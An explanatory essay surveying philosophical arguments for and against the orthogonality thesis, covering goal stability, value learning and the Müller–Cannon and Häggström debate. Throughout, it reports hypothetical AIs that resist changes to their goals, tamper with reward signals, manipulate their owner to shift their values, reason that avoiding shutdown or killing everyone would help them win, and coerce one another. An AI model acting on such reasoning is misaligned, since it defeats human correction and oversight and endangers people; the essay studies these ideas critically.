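# Does intelligence constrain final goals? Philosophical arguments against the orthogonality thesis

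## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and why would an intelligent agent keep its goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis matters mainly as a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Those arguments would be much weaker if the intelligence that made a machine dangerous also guaranteed that its goals were decent.

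Several philosophers dispute the thesis, or the use that others make of it. Steve Petersen, Wolfhart Totschnig, and Vincent Müller with Michael Cannon argue in different ways that a sufficiently intelligent agent would reinterpret, question or revise the goal it started with. Such arguments may try to show that an intelligent agent could change its final goal, that it probably would, or that it must. Bostrom can accept that an agent could, but his thesis would be in serious trouble if most goals were ones that a highly intelligent agent must abandon. The claim that it probably would falls between these two. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if superintelligent systems very probably had good goals, the thesis would still be true as stated, but the case for existential risk would be weaker.

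### The thesis and its qualifications

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Most people want money for what it buys, and want freedom from pain for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point stands for a possible agent. Some agents at the high end of the intelligence axis care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating the decimals of pi. He restated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with arguments that differ little from the article's, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014).

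The thesis has two important qualifications. "In principle" means that a combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, though it may be hard to build. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also restricts "intelligence" to instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and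 the thesis requires only instrumental skill. Müller and Cannon object to restricting intelligence in this way.

So the thesis is about which agents could exist, and it doesn't predict which ones engineers will build. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes it as a statement about the space of possible designs, which contains at least one agent that pursues paperclips and also contains kind agents. Bostrom adds in his conclusion that a superintelligence devoted to the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. (A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.) His comparison is a separate claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it.

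The phrase "can freely vary", which Bostrom also uses, leaves something open. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, separate two readings:

- On the strong reading, more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any given environment.
- On the weak reading, for more or less any such pair there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

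The difference between the strong and weak theses matters when other agents are present. A paperclip maximiser with no rivals can keep its goal, but one among powerful competitors may have to give up part of its goal to survive. If so, the strong thesis is false and the weak one still holds, as Miller and colleagues conclude. Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" differently. His weak form is only that an agent can exist for every tractable goal, and his strong form adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires.

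### The goal-stability argument

An agent that was superintelligent and devoted to making paperclips for only one afternoon would satisfy the thesis. Whether it would keep that goal is a separate question, for which Bostrom relies on an argument the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. The argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent seldom knows which outcome an act will bring, so it weighs each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

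EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

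Suppose the agent is considering whether to change its own utility function. To apply the rule, it must score the resulting futures with its present utility function, because that is the only one it has when it chooses. If it switches, its later self will work towards something else, and the future will usually contain less of what the agent values now. The agent will therefore usually score switching lower than keeping its present function.

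Suppose that an agent values only paperclips, so that its utility is simply the number of paperclips that ever exist. It considers whether to become an agent that values only thumbtacks. If it keeps its goal, it expects 1,000,000 paperclips. If it switches, it expects 1,000, the few it will have made before the change takes effect. The comparison is

EU(keep) = 1,000,000 > EU(switch) = 1,000

and the agent keeps its goal. It may foresee that its later self would make five million thumbtacks and be entirely satisfied with them. That makes no difference, because thumbtacks count for nothing in the function that does the scoring.

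In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) illustrates the argument with an agent that loves books and a malicious arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can see that more people would then die. An agent can also object to a change that doesn't reverse its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that resists having checkers added to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

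Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of better means. He and Omohundro also allow exceptions in which changing a final goal would serve that same goal. If the paperclip agent had expected a rival to destroy it unless it switched goals, it might have expected more paperclips from switching than from keeping its goal. The argument therefore supports the claim that an intelligent agent normally would not change its final goal, which is weaker than the claim that it could not.

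In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument that an intelligent agent would keep its goal, and found that it holds only for agents designed in a certain way. They use the example of a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues asked what three types of agent would do if they discovered this bug.

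The type they call "hedonistic" values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The command guarantees this agent a utility of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, so rewriting the goal is optimal. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes in itself. It sees nothing to gain or lose from the command and may alter itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that its altered self would no longer care about winning. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever changes a realistic agent makes to itself, its actions remain optimal by its original utility function. Their proof strengthened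 a similar result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concedes that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original standard. The mathematics shows that, to keep its goal, an agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge the future by its current utility function. Greater intelligence should help with foresight, but it is much less clear that it helps with the second condition, which seems to depend on how the agent is built. One can reply that the hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, never changed its final goal. Miller and colleagues argue this about a machine that tampers with its own internal score counter: the machine's final goal was a high score from the start, and its designers had misread it. This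 reply saves the principle, but it makes it harder to say what an agent's final goal is before seeing what the agent does when it can rewrite itself.

### Hume and Kant on what moves an agent

The goal-stability argument assumes that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it. If a belief could motivate an agent on its own, the paperclip maximiser might stop making paperclips after coming to believe they are worthless. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have debated whether beliefs alone can motivate action.

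David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that our passions supply the ends of action and reason works out how to reach them. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". For example, my belief that a stranger is hungry leads me to share my lunch only if I also have a relevant desire, such as a wish that people not go hungry.

Immanuel Kant held that reason alone can move us to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* describes his ethics as resting on a reason that is "practical in itself", with duty as a motive of its own. For Kant, someone who sees that she ought to help can help for that reason, whatever she feels like doing. Elizabeth Radcliffe, quoted in Beauchamp's *The Philosopher Of The Passions* (2011), reports that some of Hume's present-day opponents think we can use reason to choose our ends, by examining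 our desires and asking which are consistent with the demands of rationality.

If Hume is right, one objection to the orthogonality thesis collapses. The objection is that great intelligence would bring certain beliefs, say about what is good, and that these beliefs would bring certain motives. Bostrom welcomes the support but denies that he needs it, and he describes three ways in which his thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong:

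- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motives its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not bring with it the particular beliefs that motivate on their own.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and to point that system at any goal whatever.

The thesis could survive in any of these ways, but Bostrom does not show that any of them holds, and a determined Kantian would contest at least the first two. They still shift the burden of proof to critics. A critic who refutes Hume must also show that every highly intelligent agent would come to hold a motivating belief, and that this belief would outweigh the agent's existing goals.

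### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, gives the fullest direct defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay efficient, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe will not function at all. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to manage. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. By intelligence he means efficiency at achieving goals in general situations. He sets aside the debate about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.

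Armstrong's argument has three steps, the first of which concerns agents that exist only in theory. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises a reward signal. No computer could run it, but its definition works with any reward, so at this level any goal is possible. Armstrong then imagines such a super-agent designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that there is some goal for which neither the super-agent nor a human society could build such a machine, even if the society had a million years and vast resources.

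Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human ability. The thesis is trivially true for designs with a separate slot for the utility function. For other designs, he points to the spread of human motives, from saints to serial killers, and assumes that if we can build human-level AI, we can copy any of them. To widen the range further, he argues that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task. A single program could combine gunman and victim, with a simple monitor that punishes a capable planner for missing its target. The whole system would then pursue whatever the monitor measures.

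Armstrong acknowledges that superhuman AI is the hard case, because whatever process produces it might steer every such AI towards the same few goals. He responds with the goal-stability argument that designers with a given goal, including an AI that improves itself, would do all they could to stop their creation from drifting away from that goal. He also describes an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle which action would serve that goal best, the two together would act as a superintelligence with that goal.

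The three steps differ in strength. Armstrong presents the case for theoretical agents as direct evidence, but says only that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build. He also grants that his arguments are weaker against the modest claim that superintelligences could not have some kinds of goal than against the claim that they would all converge on a few. A critic might add that the oracle construction puts the intelligence and the goal in separate components, so it doesn't show what would happen in a single mind that could apply its full intelligence to its own goal.

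Critics can therefore ask three questions. The first is whether the content of a goal is fixed, as assumed in the expected-utility calculation, or whether an agent must partly work out what its goal is. The second is whether a general intelligence, one that can think about anything a human can, would reflect on its goal as well as on the means to it. The third is whether coming to see its goal as unjustified would move such an agent to drop it.

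## Can an agent learn its final goal by reasoning?

A paperclip maximiser has to know what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at a touch. His most important question is whether an object just like an ordinary paperclip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser has a reason to leave people alone.

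Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but many would remain. If they gave the machine a sample paperclip and told it to make more like it, they would still have to specify whether the copies should share its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Human happiness is even harder to specify, since philosophers can't agree on a definition even in ordinary language. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn a goal this complex. Petersen agrees, and he thinks this could lead the agent to act ethically, because an agent that must learn its final goal must reason about it, and that reasoning may lead it to take other people's goals into account.

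### Hume's dilemma

An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it helps with some further goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It learned to value its queen because keeping her usually helps it win, but it will sacrifice her in the rare positions where that wins the game.

A final goal has no further goal behind it, so it is unclear what an agent could check it against. Petersen calls this problem Hume's dilemma. If the paperclip maximiser changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must appeal to some standard that the paperclip goal failed to meet, and that standard was the agent's real final goal all along. If it has no such reason, the change is arbitrary, and the agent has learned no more than someone whose character happens to improve after a blow to the head. Either way, it seems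 that no agent can learn a final goal.

People often seem to learn final goals by reasoning. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, and we think he is better for it. Petersen rejects the objection that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it. He argues that "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone who hasn't yet worked out what it consists of, and he sees no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and finding out what the end is.

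Philosophers call this specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of filling in vague ends. In Petersen's view, coherence reasoning guides this process. The agent adjusts its beliefs and goals to fit one another, and any of them can be revised. An agent whose goal both requires and rules out clips under 20 nanometres long has to change that goal. An agent that believes a certain material doesn't exist can't coherently want clips made of it. In the later paper, Petersen compares the process to planning the seating at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests by how well they get on, then tries different arrangements to raise the total.

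Petersen at first treated coherence as a standard definite enough to guide an agent but too formal to be a goal. By 2020 he was willing to say that maximal coherence is the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable final goal, which concedes the first half of the dilemma. He added that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it must already want something, such as food or images of paperclips, for its beliefs and goals to cohere around. So two equally coherent agents that start out wanting different things could end up with different goals.

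### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Bostrom's favoured design for a machine that learns its goal, which he calls AI-VL, adapts a 2011 proposal by the computer scientist Daniel Dewey. The machine considers many possible utility functions and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. "Right" means that the function meets a fixed "value criterion" that the designers supply. In Bostrom's example, the machine is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. It scores a possible world *w* by averaging:

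Û(w) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is the right function | w) · Uᵢ(w)

It then chooses acts by their expected score, like any other agent that maximises expected utility.

Suppose the machine is considering only two functions. U₁ counts any clip-shaped object, and U₂ counts only clips that someone could use. The machine gives U₁ a probability of *p* and U₂ a probability of 1 − *p*.

| Possible world | U₁ | U₂ | Average score |
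|---|---|---|---|
| Everything turned into clips | 1 | 0 | p |
| A modest stock of usable clips | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p |

The two worlds score the same when *p* = 1 − 0.9*p*, which makes *p* about 0.53. If the machine thinks U₁ is 70% likely to be right, it prefers to turn everything into clips, by 0.7 to 0.37. If it then learns more about why people buy paperclips and lowers *p* to 0.3, it prefers the modest stock, by 0.73 to 0.3, so the change in its beliefs reverses what it does.

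The result depends heavily on how the two functions are scaled. Here both run from 0 to 1. If U₁ instead gave a point for every clip, a world with a trillion clips would score a trillion times *p*, and the machine would prefer the modest stock only if it thought U₁ almost certainly wrong. Evidence about what the designers meant doesn't by itself show how to compare the two scales.

Bostrom denies that such a machine ever changes its final goal. In a passage Petersen quotes, Bostrom writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". The machine's goal is always to satisfy the value criterion, and it would resist attempts to replace that criterion, as the goal-stability argument predicts. Petersen accepts this description, and he counts making a vague goal more precise as learning a final goal, whether or not we say the goal was there from the start. In that sense, he has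 shown that an intelligent agent could come to act very differently as it learned what its goal meant. But the orthogonality thesis allows for this, because two equally intelligent machines with different envelopes would still learn to pursue different things.

An agent may also have a reason to clarify its goal. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that can examine its options in more detail without knowing what distinctions it will find. The agent's present valuation of an option is assumed to equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after careful thought. Suppose an agent values two options at 5 each, and expects that more thought would leave the first at 5 but move the second to either 2 or 8, with equal probability. If it thinks first and then takes the better option, it will get 5 half the time and 8 the other half. That averages 6.5, so it should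 think first. The same assumption means the agent can't expect thought to lower its valuation of paperclips on average, because it would then already value them less. This helps explain why an intelligent agent probably would clarify a vague goal, but it gives no reason to expect the clarified goal to be ethical.

A learning machine might also tamper with the evidence. Suppose the right utility function is whatever the factory's owner says she wants, and *p* is 0.3. Instead of making a modest stock of clips for a score of 0.73, the machine could frighten the owner into asking for everything to become clips. U₁ would then be right, and the score would be 1. Petersen calls this kind of manipulation "thinkful wishing". In thinkful wishing we adjust our desires to suit what we can easily get, rather than adjusting our beliefs to suit our desires as we do in wishful thinking. An example is deciding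 that we never wanted the grapes we couldn't reach. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) warns that an agent which updates its values while working has many opportunities to steer the updates according to its existing values.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains why a well-designed value learner would not trick its owner into saying particular words. It would treat her words as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, and tricking her would make that evidence less reliable. Greater intelligence would help a machine exploit a badly chosen criterion as much as it would help it satisfy a good one.

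### From coherence to everyone's goals

An agent that learns its goal by coherence reasoning might still end up with a terrible one. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition deny this. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and so must value humanity in others. If she is right, every coherent superintelligence must be ethical. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, replied that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, considers whether reason can criticise a desire like Caligula's. He rejects the answer he gave in an earlier book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

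Petersen considers Korsgaard's view too controversial to rely on. He argues that coherence would lead to ethics when combined with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have, mainly about what makes someone the same person over time. He begins with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom argues that such a man could still be excellent at planning. Petersen answers with a similar character, the philosopher Sharon Street's Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. When Tuesday arrives, it will no longer be in the future, so she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she must defeat her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment, but that later self will know every detail of the plan. Hortense seems to change her final goal twice a week, which a good planner would prevent.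 Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

But this requirement doesn't exclude every strange goal. Street also imagines someone who stays indifferent when Tuesday comes and feels the pain with the calm of a Buddhist monk. Petersen agrees that this person is coherent. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that someone so calm isn't really suffering, so there is nothing odd about the preference. Chappell instead considers a man who prefers intense suffering on a Tuesday to moderate suffering on a Wednesday, even if someone will trick him into believing that the Tuesday is a Wednesday and he will therefore suffer as much as on any other day. Chappell finds this irrational, but he appeals to intuition and doesn't show that the man's plans conflict. A paperclip maximiser's plans needn't conflict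 either, since its goal is the same every day.

Petersen next extends an agent's concern from its future selves to its copies. Software can duplicate itself, and there may be no fact about which copy is the original agent. Bostrom suggests that we might then identify agents by "teleological threads", chains of selves and copies that share a goal. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to care whether it makes tomorrow's clips itself or a copy does. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that the distinction between persons was fundamental, and Petersen thinks that easy copying would make this hard to believe. Extending concern to copies is plausible, but the copies cooperate because they all want paperclips, so this doesn't yet give the machine any concern for people who want something else.

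Petersen then extends the argument to the maximiser's predecessors. Because the maximiser aims its successors at its own goal, it will see that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. He infers that learning what they wanted is at least highly relevant to learning what it wants. The designers presumably wanted clips for holding paper together, so the machine would settle on making useful ones.

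Dung acknowledges that he added this backward step to premises he takes from Bostrom, and it is the step most open to doubt. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because their actions will affect how far it achieves its goal, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. Dung uses the goal-stability argument against the idea that a superintelligence would adopt moral goals, but the argument applies equally to adopting the goals its designers intended.

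A comparison in Petersen's later paper makes this step harder to defend. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, partly by making sex rewarding, and we have found ways to enjoy the reward without reproducing. Petersen doesn't think this makes reproduction our one true final goal. He could reply that evolution, unlike a designer, has no intentions. But parents do, and a daughter who knows that her parents raised her to be a surgeon can become a musician without being incoherent.

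The backward step works much better for a machine whose goal refers to its designers' intentions, as the goal in the envelope does. Such a machine would study what its designers meant because its goal is to achieve it. But it would respect their wishes because they designed it to, and a machine built without such a goal could be just as intelligent.

A designer might also have evil intentions. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who builds the machine to turn everyone into paperclips, as revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. He replies that she has predecessors too, and that the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans. While it was still learning its goal, it would not be settled which thread it belonged to. It would therefore look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning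 is.

The lack of a sharp line doesn't show that there is no difference. We can tell noon from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Coherence reasoning also requires weighting goals, and a machine could take everyone's goals into account while giving most of them almost no weight. Gibbard's Caligula could know exactly what each of his subjects wanted and use that knowledge to hurt them.

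Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, lower than he would have said before reading Bostrom's book. Each claim in the argument seems plausible to him, but they are less likely to all be true. For example, if the argument had six steps, each 82% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be about 30% likely to hold. He thinks a 30% chance is still large enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety.

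The estimate also has an exception for simple goals. If engineers defined a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about what to make. Petersen suspects that a goal this simple couldn't support real superintelligence, but admits that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble". Totschnig thinks even an exact technical definition wouldn't keep a fixed meaning as the machine learned.

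### Blending a complex goal from simple ones

By 2020 Petersen was more pessimistic, and described his earlier argument as the best comfort he could offer in response to Bostrom, and "pretty cold" comfort at that. He now thought an intelligent system could apparently value any goal, however foreign to us, and warned that it was "mere anthropomorphizing" to think such a system couldn't value paperclips. This comes close to accepting the orthogonality thesis. In the later paper he therefore asks how designers could get a machine to learn a good goal, and no longer relies on intelligence to supply one.

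A machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a pile of paperclips could earn the reward by taping a photograph of a pile over the lens. Petersen suggests rewarding several things at once, such as the sight of the pile, the feel of wire passing through the machine and the tinkle of clips. Faking all of these together would be harder, and making actual paperclips is what they have in common. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal".

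He makes the same point about a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. We can't easily tell whether the frog wanted a fly or just a dark moving spot. If it snapped only at things that were also warm and smelled right, "fly" would be a better description of what it wanted. For human happiness, the signals might include smiles, laughter, self-reports and certain brain scans. A machine rewarded for smiles alone might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces, as Yudkowsky has warned. A machine that had to balance many imperfect signals might have to work out what they are all signs of.

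The designers would still need rules for combining the signals. Petersen illustrates the difficulty with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives. In Petersen's simplified version there are three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

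Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Petersen argues that the choice of weights isn't arbitrary, because we worry over such decisions as though some combinations really would be better for us. He takes this as a sign that the simple values add up to a further, vaguer one, something like happiness.

A machine would have to work out that further value from whatever signals and rules its designers gave it, and a slightly different mixture might lead it to a different value. Petersen calls this the recipe problem. Cooks can improve a recipe by trial and error, but he fears that a failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

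## If a superintelligence can reflect on its goal, why would it not revise it?

A machine with the exactly specified goal of making paperclips would know what counts as a paperclip, but it might still ask whether paperclips are worth making. People ask this kind of question about their own lives, and a superintelligence should be able to think about anything people can. Müller and Cannon (2021) use this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* to attack the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but argue that this kind of intelligence is too limited to threaten our survival.

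### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument for existential risk, here meaning the risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. Engineers could realistically build a superintelligence, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. It goes back to predictions like I. J. Good's in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines. They think this premise requires general intelligence, because it describes a mind like ours with more of the same abilities. They think the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence. In the standard theory of rational choice, which AI researchers usually adopt, the system receives a goal from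 outside and gets better at achieving it without ever evaluating the goal.

An argument fails if a key word changes meaning partway through. "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark" has two true premises if "light" refers first to weight and then to colour, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon think the argument for existential risk fails in the same way, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes.

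One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence should also be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of general intelligence. If the other part is the ability to reflect on goals, reflection might rule out some goals even if instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, just as a speed limiter can keep a car from going as fast as its engine allows. To repair the argument, one must use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn.

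### Could a general intelligence keep a bizarre goal?

If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis implausible. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. People also decide which of two conflicting goals matters more, and they can imagine moral progress in themselves and their societies. Müller and Cannon see four ways in which a superintelligence might differ:

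- It might be unable to reflect on its goals.
- It might be able to reflect on them but never do so.
- It might reflect on them but never revise them.
- It might revise them but fail to act on the new ones.

They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so a defender of the thesis would need substantial new arguments to show that a general intelligence would not do the same.

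The human example shows only that a general intelligence could revise its goals, which Bostrom can accept. Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's formulation doesn't deny such a relation. It allows a machine to reflect at length on its paperclip goal and keep it.

### Could a purely instrumental intelligence be dangerous?

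Müller and Cannon next suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play board games better than any human but pose no existential risk. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares.

Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. Told to maximise its performance, it works out that it needs computing power and electricity and that it has to survive, and it may conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to keep winning. To reach that conclusion, the computer has to think beyond the game. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, after the "frame problem" in AI, the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation. An adult playing chess with a small child widens the frame when she remembers that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lets the child win.

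They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that to endanger humanity, a machine would need something like the general's ability. They ask why a machine that can see the relevance of its power supply would fail to see the relevance of reflecting on its goal.

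To show how arbitrary this limit seems, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo, and list four thoughts that the argument for existential risk lets it have and ten that the argument seems to rule out. These are some of them:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
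| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances, so I should do it. | Some things are more important than winning at Go. |

The inaccessible thoughts include both predictions and judgments about what to do. The thought that world domination may cause suffering is a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would need to make many such predictions. Another thought is that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. A good planner would know that stabbing hurts, but it would need some standard besides winning at Go to conclude that it should avoid stabbing.

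So Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous machine would need a broad understanding of the world, including what people value. But the comparison with the general doesn't support a stronger claim, because she can redefine the problem to win the war without asking whether the war is just.

Müller and Cannon conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They warn that highly capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people design or use it badly. They also admit they may be mistaken, and think the stakes are high enough to justify more research.

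### Häggström's answers to the four possibilities

The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, defends the argument for existential risk. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he considers the four possibilities and rejects the first and the last. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because it can do any thinking that humans can do. He also argues that it would act on any goal it revised, because in AI a system's goal is simply what it acts to achieve.

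Häggström is less sure whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since planning requires this. Humans find it useful to step back and consider their lives as a whole, and they seem to do so more than other animals. Häggström calls it wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do so even more, and he thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine.

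He disagrees with Müller and Cannon mainly about whether reflection would lead a superintelligence to revise its goal. He relies on the goal-stability argument. If a paperclip maximiser wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and so would usually keep its original goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine which did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. This reply is the first half of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, and it makes the claim that final goals are stable very hard to refute, since any apparent counterexample can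 be redescribed in the same way. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

He does describe one way to persuade a paperclip maximiser to change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will make 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and maintain them. If the machine believes all this, the comparison is

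EU(refuse) = 0 < EU(obey) = 10¹⁷

and it rewrites its goal. If it suspected a bluff, it would have to weigh the odds. Suppose it trusted the promise but expected to make 10²⁰ paperclips if the threat turned out to be empty. It would then obey only if it thought the chance of an empty threat was below one in a thousand.

Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical accounts of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial account that its proponents designed partly to make agents resist blackmail. Even if the example works, the machine gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it has learned that ecosystems are valuable, so the example doesn't show that reflection would improve an agent's goals.

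### Considering a thought and accepting it

In the ultimatum, the machine thinks about other agents, its own goal and the distant future, all to get more paperclips. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he proposes that all intelligence is instrumental. If so, "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises.

He also finds an ambiguity in the AlphaGo+++ list. A thought may be "accessible" to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence has weak access to every thought on the list, since humans can consider them all. But it may not have strong access to all of them, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

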